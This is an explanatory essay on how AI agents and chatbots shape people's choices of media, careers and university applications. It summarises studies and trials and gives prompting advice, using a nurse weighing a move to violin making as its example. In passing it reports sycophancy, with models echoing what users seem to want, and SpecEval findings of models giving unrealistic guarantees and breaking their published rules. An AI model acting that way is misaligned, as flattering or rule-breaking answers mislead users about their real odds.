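When people delegate a choice to an AI agent, the agent's choice replaces their own. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied such agents in two settings and found that generic and personalised agents narrow people's choices in different ways.

The first study used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. For each person, GPT-4o made up to 50 choices between two pages that the person already followed. A generic version of GPT-4o received no information about the person, while a personalised version received their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair, which represented the person's own mix of interests.

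Both agents favoured popular pages. The generic agent's selections were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the baseline, and the personalised agent's were 0.08 less. But the personalised agent reduced the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. It also chose pages whose followers had more similar personalities, while the generic agent chose pages with a slightly wider mix of followers than the baseline.

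In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150. Agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues. This time the personalised agent worked from a summary of the person's past ChatGPT messages. The table shows how far the agents differed from the people, in standard deviations.

| Agent | Distinctiveness | Range of categories | Range of content |
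| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalised | +0.74 | about the same | −0.18 |

The generic agent picked much more popular items than people did, though from a wider range. The personalised agent picked less popular items than people did, but its picks were more similar to one another. The generic agent favoured popular items about ten times as strongly as in the first study, presumably because it could now choose the most famous titles in the catalogue rather than choosing between two pages the person already liked.

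These results tell us more about typicality than about homogenisation. Matz and colleagues defined a distinctive choice as an unpopular one and did not measure how much people's lists overlapped. An agent that gave everyone the same twelve obscure films would score as highly distinctive. The personalised agent's score therefore doesn't show whether it made people's lists more different from one another, though it may well have.

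Personalised agents also did not reliably give unusual people unusual selections. When an agent worked from the general summary, people with rare tastes were hardly more likely than others to get rare items. Agents given a person's actual choices of films, books or podcasts were better at recognising who was unusual, but they narrowed the selections further. Choosing one item at a time also narrowed selections more than choosing the whole set at once.

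When people made the final decision themselves, the AI had little effect on how unusual or varied their choices were. ChatGPT sorted the catalogue for some participants, with or without personal information, while others saw it in random order. The three groups were almost the same on both measures. However, everyone could still see all 150 items, whereas a nurse who asks a chatbot what else she could do may get only three suggestions and not see the careers it leaves out.

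Choosing a film or a Facebook page is also a frequent, low-stakes decision. A bad film wastes only an evening, so people can safely let an agent pick one, but they are less likely to let an agent resign from a job for them.

### Values that moved together, advice that did not

Most people who ask a model about their careers will make the decision themselves and use the model to think it through. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied how that affects people's values. Their 200 American participants wrote advice for strangers facing real dilemmas taken from Reddit. One stranger had been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner preferred to stay. Another, aged 18, wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law.

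Each participant wrote advice on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think but never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

All three models moved people toward "personal focus", meaning they gave more weight to their own interests and achievements relative to tradition, security and other people. Compared with the group that only read the summary, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The shift had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI. It could still matter if someone makes a decision during or just after the conversation.

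The shift came mainly from achievement and status values, so it does not look like a pull toward caution. For someone like the nurse, it might make a promotion more attractive without making the workbench much more so.

Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation, but the advice written by people who had used the same model was not detectably more alike than the advice written by people who had read the summary. Each model gave very similar replies to different people, so this result suggests that participants added enough of their own to keep their advice varied.

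This result offers little reassurance. With about 17 texts per model and dilemma, the study could easily have missed a modest convergence, and the researchers warn against reading the result as proof of no effect. They also compared the meaning of whole texts without recording what each one recommended, so the comparison might not have shown it if every participant had told the stranger to take the job, but for different reasons.

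After talking to a model, people became more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but not detectably in which values they put first. By the third dilemma, their rankings varied less in strength than the comparison group's, partly because people in the comparison group had grown more different from one another.

Matz and colleagues suggest that AI's effect on variety may depend on how much of the choice people hand over, which would fit both sets of results. In the values experiment, people handed over very little of the choice, since the models could not make suggestions. Nobody seems to have tested the middle case, where a model recommends a career and the person decides.

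### When too many people get the same good advice

A degree programme has a limited number of places, so advice that would be good for one applicant can become bad when many others receive it too. Film recommendations don't have this problem because any number of people can watch the same film.

Suppose ten programmes have 100 places each, and 1,000 applicants can each make one application. If they spread out evenly, everyone gets in. If 400 apply to one programme and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, 300 applicants get no place and 300 places stay empty. Starting from an even spread, this happens if a third of applicants follow advice to apply to the same programme. Each additional 1% of applicants who follow it leaves nine more people without a place. If advice changed the same share of choices here as the chatbot did for prescriptions, about 41 of the 1,000 would miss out.

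Advice that makes people more alike matters more when it reaches a chatbot's hundred million users than when it reaches a consultant's twenty clients. Education experts in China have warned that relying on AI could cause a surge in similar applications, according to CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026). AI use is widespread enough for this to happen. Zhang (2026), in *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*, cites an iiMedia Research estimate that 78.4% of candidates have used AI to look for universities or draft an application plan. But that estimate only covers use, and nobody appears to have published data on whether the applications have become more alike.

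China's admissions system reduces the problem because candidates submit ranked lists. Chen (2026) explains in *2026高考咨询Q&A*, a guide for candidates, that the system takes candidates in order of exam score and goes down each one's list, which can have dozens of entries, until it finds a university with room. A candidate who misses a crowded first choice is still considered for the second, without penalty. In the example, the 300 rejected applicants could fill the 300 empty places if they had listed those programmes.

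A list of programmes protects an applicant less when other applicants submit the same list. If 400 applicants list the same three programmes, which have 300 places in total, at least 100 of them will be left out. The Chinese system also sends each candidate's file to only one university per round. If that university rejects the candidate, the rest of the list doesn't count, and the candidate has to wait for a later round.

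Even when everyone gets a place, crowding changes who gets into which university. The scores needed will rise at universities the AI recommends and fall at those it leaves out. Candidates who ignore the advice may then get into a better university than their score would normally allow. If the AI relies on last year's cut-offs, its advice would also get worse as more people followed it.

The companies say they already vary their recommendations. The Chinese commentary *1290万考生，命运交给AI的第一个夏天* (版君, 2026) repeats the claim that Alibaba's Qwen gives completely different plans to two candidates from the same province with the same score and subjects. If true, this would greatly reduce crowding. The claim would be easy to check by requesting a thousand plans for the same score and counting how often each university appears.

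### Students also react to news about AI

If a country's students started choosing the same subjects, chatbots might not be the cause. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports an October 2025 survey in which 16% of about 3,800 US students said they had already changed their field of study because of AI's potential impact. Those students may have read the same headlines or talked to parents who shared their worries.

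Such news can move many people in similar directions. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that 26% of the students who had switched went into the social sciences, 17% into business and 13% into technology. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 70% of technology students had thought at least a fair amount about changing field because of AI, compared with 52% of engineering students. The exact percentages are uncertain because the respondents came from an opt-in panel and judged their own motives.

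News about automation may discourage students from choosing computing while chatbots encourage it, since models asked for the best fields to study nearly always put AI first. To take invented numbers, if chatbots raised the share of students who choose computing by 5 percentage points and fear of automation lowered it by 8, the share would fall by 3 points. Anyone who looked only at enrolment statistics would conclude that the advice had no effect or that it discouraged students from computing. The two influences also overlap, because a chatbot's answers about the job market may be based on the same articles that frightened the student.

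### Trials that could settle it

A randomised trial avoids this problem because the news reaches every group equally. Three registered trials are testing AI advice on real choices of education or work, but none has published results yet.

The first study concerns Chinese university applications. Many Chinese students apply too cautiously and end up at a less selective university than they could have reached, although ranking an ambitious choice first is safe. *The Effect of Simulated College Admissions with AI Advice* (Chen, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 900 students who had their exam scores but had not yet submitted their lists. One group gets an explanation of the system, a second also plays six rounds of a simulated application game, and a third plays the game with AI advice. The researchers predict that the third group will make the boldest first choices in their real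 applications and get into the best universities.

If they are right, AI advice will have made students less cautious and less typical. In a pilot with 109 students, the game alone made first choices bolder by almost half a standard deviation, so the effect of the AI advice is best judged by comparing the two groups that play the game. The trial will provide little evidence about crowding. Everyone in the AI group sees the same advice, but it concerns an imaginary applicant in the game, and 300 students are too few to affect cut-offs across two provinces. The students received the advice around the start of July, but the registry listed no results as of October 13, 2026.

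The German trial, described in *AI and Study Choice* (Hertweck, 2026), is much larger, with a planned 15,000 students who will finish school in 2027. All of them can ask a chatbot questions. For one group, the chatbot also describes the fields they say they are considering, and for another it adds specific degree programmes. Because the control group has the chatbot too, the trial can show the effect of unprompted suggestions, but not the effect of having a chatbot. A follow-up in September 2027 will record what the students chose. The main registered outcomes concern how well the choices fit and how confident students feel, but with 5,000 students in each group, the data could also show whether suggestions made the choices less varied.

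*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (2026) compares AI with human advisers, which *AI and Study Choice* does not. It randomly assigns about 4,000 young jobseekers to a human mentor, an AI career guide called Compass, both, or neither. The main outcomes, measured six to nine months later, include employment, earnings and how well each person's job matches the preferences they stated before getting any advice. The last measure approximates what would serve each person best, a baseline that almost every audit lacks.

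The Kenyan trial will also record how many fields people search in. A narrower search isn't necessarily worse, since people may do better by concentrating on work that suits them than by applying for everything. The AI then encourages half of Compass users to act on its recommendation, with instructions not to push them toward jobs that are merely easy to get. The guidance was due to end in September 2026, so the main results are unlikely before 2027.

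## How to get and give advice that fits an unusual person

Suppose the nurse types a single line saying that she is 45, works on a hospital ward and would like to become an instrument maker. She might get an answer like this one, which is invented:

> "It's wonderful that you've found something you love! A career change at 45 is a big step, so you may want to consider the financial risks. You could keep making violins as a hobby while you explore your options. You might also look at roles that build on your experience, such as nurse educator, health coach or case manager."

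The answer isn't wrong, given how little information the model has, but it would suit almost any restless nurse. She can get a better one by changing what she tells the model and what she asks. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure, so the evidence covers individual steps, and some of it involves other kinds of questions.

### Stating the facts and asking for the odds

The most useful facts for the nurse to include are those that would change the estimate of her chances or of what she would lose if she failed. She could write that she has built two violins, that her evening-class teacher thinks highly of them, and that a local workshop would take her on for a year at 30,000. She takes home 60,000 now, spends 40,000 a year and has 25,000 in savings. She doesn't yet know whether the hospital would give her a year's unpaid leave. She should also say what she wants from the change,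 for example that she would accept permanently lower pay to work with her hands. Without that, the model's advice may use salary as the measure of success.

More detail helps only if the model uses it, and models used it more in the study of financial advice than in the study of business strategy. The nurse should describe her relevant traits instead of using labels that invite stereotypes, and she can leave out her first name and sex.

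Before she asks for advice, she should ask for the base rate, meaning how often people in a similar position succeed. For example, she could ask what share of people who start training as instrument makers in their forties still earn a living from it five years later. The model's answer to "should I?" combines the odds with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, so she can't tell whether a discouraging reply reflects poor odds or a low tolerance for risk. If she gets the odds separately, she can decide for herself whether they are good enough. A 10% chance may justify a trial year for one nurse but not for another.

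If no such figure exists, the model may make one up. She should ask for a source, open it and check that it includes the people who gave up. If the model has no source, its number is a guess, and success stories may have inflated it.

### Asking for several options at once

Repeating a question is a slow way to find unusual options. If a model suggests a certain path in 2% of its answers, five fresh conversations have only about a 10% chance of turning it up. Asking for a list works better, probably because models can describe a range of answers more accurately than they can sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the mix of digits the researchers wanted. Similarly, a model might correctly report that a fifth of nurses who leave the ward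 go into administration, yet hardly ever suggest it.

With verbalized sampling, the user takes advantage of this by asking for several answers at once, each with a probability. The technique comes from the paper that attributed narrow answers to raters' preference for familiar text. The version that Geng and colleagues used sets the number of responses, asks the model to estimate each probability between 0 and 1, and tells it to sample at random from "the full distribution".

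Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list rather than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on simple questions with many possible answers. A single answer covered about 6% of the possibilities, while lists of up to ten covered 43% to 48%. In one version of the test, with lists of up to 100, GPT-4o covered 93% when asked only for all the answers and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities raised a small Llama model's coverage from 92% to 94%.

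Numbers can still help the nurse if she asks separately for roughly what share of people in her position take each path and how likely each path is to work out for her. In verbalized sampling, the probability is how likely the model would be to give that answer, not how likely the plan is to work, so an option marked 3% could be an excellent idea that people rarely suggest. She should also request six or eight options, including some that few nurses take, because a list of three may contain only the usual suggestions.

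*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a further step in which a program picks one of the listed answers at random. That makes sense for its example, jokes about coffee, but the nurse should read the whole list and choose for herself.

It is less clear how much asking for variety lowers the quality of answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful answers, and Jain and colleagues found that general requests for diversity introduced wrong answers. *DIVERGE* (2026) found that simply adding prompts for diversity worked poorly in systems that retrieve documents before answering. A chatbot that searches the web works similarly, so it may be better to get the list first and look up each option afterwards.

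None of these studies measured the quality of career suggestions. A poor suggestion does the nurse little harm if she can recognise it, but a school-leaver who knows nothing about the jobs on the list may not recognise it.

### What would change the answer

The nurse can then ask the model what evidence would change its recommendation. A useful answer is something she can check, such as whether the hospital will hold her job, or whether a violin maker who has never met her teacher thinks her instruments would sell.

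The study of racially stereotypical recommendations found that models' explanations of what their answers depend on aren't always correct, so the nurse should change the fact in question and ask again in a new conversation. If the explanation was that the right to return was decisive, but the advice is the same without it, she should ignore the explanation.

A cheap, reversible trial can often supply the missing evidence. The year at the workshop would be one, if the hospital confirms the leave in writing. But a trial can easily test the wrong thing. If she spends the year carving and enjoys it, she still won't know whether anyone will pay for her work. She could decide beforehand what would persuade her to continue, such as selling two instruments or having steady repair work by the ninth month, when she can still tell the hospital she is coming back.

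### Asking again without showing a preference

Models tend to give the answer the user seems to want, so the nurse should repeat the question in a new conversation, with memory of earlier chats switched off. She can describe the case as a colleague's and avoid hinting at the answer she hopes for. Some models endorse whatever the question proposes, so she could also ask once whether the colleague should go and once whether the colleague should stay.

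She can remove too much. She should leave out how much she wants to hear a yes, but include her two years of Saturdays at the workbench, because they are evidence that the trade would suit her.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, states that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. If the estimated odds rise when she sounds keen, the model may be breaking that rule, or its answers may vary at random. Repeating each version of the question a few times would show which, but the estimate is unreliable either way. If the odds stay the same and only the recommendation changes, the decision may be close, in which case her own priorities should settle it. Matching answers are only mildly reassuring, because they come from the same model.

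### Talking to people who took the path

People who have made the same change can give her information a model may not have, such as how long it took to sell a first violin in her region. She could look for everyone who started a particular course in a given year, including those who went back to their old work, to avoid hearing only from those who succeeded.

Even talking to a whole class gives only a rough idea of the odds. If one person in ten succeeds, a class of twelve has a 28% chance of containing no successes. The conversations are more useful for learning what went wrong for people and whether she would face the same problems.

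After all this, a good answer to the nurse might look like the following, which is also invented:

> "I wouldn't resign, but I would take the workshop's offer if the hospital agrees in writing to hold your post for a year. I found no reliable figures on how many people who start at your age make a living from violin making, so my estimate of one in ten is a guess. You would spend about 10,000 more than you earned, which leaves 15,000, or four and a half months of your current spending. Before accepting, I would show the violins to two makers who don't know your teacher, and turn the offer down if neither thinks you could sell your work after a year's training. If the hospital refuses the leave, I would ask for a three-day week instead. It's also worth asking the workshop about repairs, which may bring in money sooner than new violins."

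The model could be wrong about any of this, but the nurse can check most of it before she gives anything up.

### Broader searches and safer choices

Looking at more options doesn't necessarily lead people to choose riskier ones. *Expanding Horizons* (Badini, Gehrke and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 626 ninth-graders in rural Cambodia that used a tablet app without AI. In an earlier survey of similar students, 85% wanted to be a teacher, a doctor or a police officer.

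One group of students took three tests about their interests and then saw 18 occupations, with those that best matched their answers first. The comparison group answered questions about gender norms and climate change, then saw the same 18 occupations in the same sets, but with the sets in random order. Both groups could read about the jobs for up to 17 minutes.

| Share of reading time spent on | Comparison group | Effect of the interest tests and matched order |
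| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs other than teacher, doctor and police officer | 53% | +9 points |
| Jobs that require a university degree | 46% | −8 points |
| Jobs that require a high-school diploma | 16% | +6 points |

Both groups read for about the same total time. The shift from university jobs to high-school jobs came mainly from students with lower grades, although the app gave them no feedback on their ability. The shift did not depend on their parents' work or wealth, so the app doesn't seem to have steered poor students in particular away from university. Badini and colleagues think the high-school jobs may be more attainable for struggling students, but caution against concluding that these students are inherently better suited to those jobs.

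Part of the effect came from the questions alone, because students who had taken the interest tests picked more jobs outside the usual three even before they saw the occupations in matched order. This is a reason for a chatbot to ask people about their interests before it suggests anything. The app also avoided the narrowing that personalised agents caused when they chose films and books, perhaps because it changed only the order of the careers and kept all 18 on the screen.

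However, the two groups' aspirations did not differ detectably at the end of the half-day workshop. In *Unlocking Young Women's Potential*, Asri evaluated a longer programme, with ten hours of career exploration, in a trial with over 6,000 mostly female students in urban India. The programme improved their planning and led them to give more weight to their own interests, but Asri found no evidence that it changed their education or training in the medium term.

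### What educators want from AI

*Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 American educators about using AI to help schoolchildren explore careers. Some wanted it to show children jobs that their families and teachers would not think of, but worried that it might steer children toward one career too early. One wanted parents and teachers to tell the system "as little as possible" about a child, so that adults' assumptions would not limit its suggestions. The nurse has good reason to tell an AI a lot about herself because, unlike a nine-year-old, she chooses which facts to give and has a decision to make.

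The educators also distrusted what a system might infer from a child's behaviour. One warned of "junk data" from students who click through an activity as if it were a test. Another wanted a timeline showing when the AI had drawn a conclusion about a student's interests, and a third wanted to check such conclusions with the student. Adults could use these controls too. If the nurse once complained to her chatbot about night shifts, she would want to know whether it now assumes she only needs a calmer post.

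Several participants wanted the AI to lead to contact with people, through conversations with teachers, visits to companies or internships. All 15 worked in one Midwestern city, and they responded to a video and a design exercise, not a working system. No students took part, and their preferences may differ.

### When a model should ask first

Most users won't follow a careful procedure, so a developer who wants them to get good advice has to build some of it into the model. The developer must first decide when the model should ask questions. OpenAI acknowledges in its rules that a model rarely has complete information about the user's aims and circumstances. The model must therefore weigh the risk of acting on incomplete information against the burden of asking for more.

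The earlier income example shows how much one question can be worth. Suppose that half of the nurses who seek advice could return to their old job after a failed trial and half could not. Over ten years, the trial is worth 651,000 on average to those who could return and 408,000 to those who couldn't, while staying is worth 600,000 to both. A model that doesn't ask whether a nurse could return should tell everyone to stay, because recommending the trial to everyone would bring an average of only 529,500. If the model asks, it can recommend the trial only to those who could return, which raises the average to 625,500, or 25,500 more per nurse than if everyone stayed.

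Few questions matter that much. Asking how long the nurse has worked on the ward, for example, probably wouldn't change the advice. People may also give up if they have to answer ten questions before getting any help, so a sensible compromise is to give a provisional answer, name the fact it depends on most, and ask about that.

Developers can also offer a wider range of options even when users don't ask for a list. Geng and colleagues describe one method in which the model first generates a short plan for the answer at a raised temperature of 1.2, then writes the full answer at the normal setting. For career advice, the software could generate several plans and show them all, so that each user sees the variety.

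*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) changes the model itself by restoring some of its layers (the successive stages of its computation) to their state before post-training. On open-ended questions with verbalized-sampling prompts, the restored models gave more varied answers than the versions they were compared with, and precision stayed high. The result held in three model families, but nobody appears to have tried the method on advice.

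### Whether to recommend or only lay out considerations

The main argument for laying out considerations without recommending a choice is that the decision belongs to the user, whose aims the model may misunderstand. The model could also give the same mistaken recommendation to many people. But withholding a recommendation can itself favour staying put. OpenAI's rules similarly describe refusing to discuss controversial subjects as an agenda that "implicitly endorses the status quo". Laying out considerations can also influence people, as the values experiment showed.

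A conditional recommendation, like the second invented answer, gives the user an opinion and the means to reject it. It works best when the choice depends on facts the model can assess, such as whether the savings would last the year. If the facts are settled and she still has to choose between more money and work she loves, the model should describe what each would involve and let her decide.

An adviser can respect someone's aims without approving of their plan. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should help without first requiring an ethical justification. By the same reasoning, the nurse shouldn't have to defend her wish to make violins.

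OpenAI's rule against sycophancy requires a model to act as a "firm sounding board" and give constructive criticism of the plan. If the nurse meant to spend all her savings on tools before selling a violin, the model should warn her that she might be unable to pay her mortgage. If she still wanted to go ahead, it could help her find cheaper tools.

The rules have changed since the October 2025 version, which contains these provisions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision mainly added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 revision clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would matter if the nurse wrongly assumed her hospital had to take her back.

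AI models don't always follow the rules written for them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules of this kind and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between developers. For example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement. Both models are old, but OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its current models still did not fully follow its rules. One reason is that the rules usually describe behaviour the company hopes to achieve within about three months.

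### Who sets the default attitude to risk

When a user hasn't stated their attitude to risk, somebody has to choose the one a model assumes. OpenAI describes a default as the model's "best guess" at what people want, which users and developers can override. The company has a reason to prefer cautious defaults, since its stated goals include protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. It has also committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

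A developer who builds a product on the model may have other interests. Suppose the nurse's hospital gave its staff a career chatbot and told it to emphasise the advantages of staying. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer's instructions generally take priority over a user's, and the company acknowledges that users may not know when a developer has overridden the model's usual objectivity. Its usage policies forbid some forms of deliberate deception, but a mild slant might be allowed. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. The nurse would therefore be wise to ask the same question of a general-purpose chatbot that her employer doesn't control.

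The user is the best person to decide how much risk to take, because only she knows how she would cope with a year of low income and no success. Until she says, defaulting to reversible steps would probably do less harm than defaulting to safe ones. OpenAI already asks its agents to prefer reversible actions when they act on a user's behalf. A model that applied the same principle to advice would suggest that the nurse take unpaid leave before resigning, without discouraging her from making violins.
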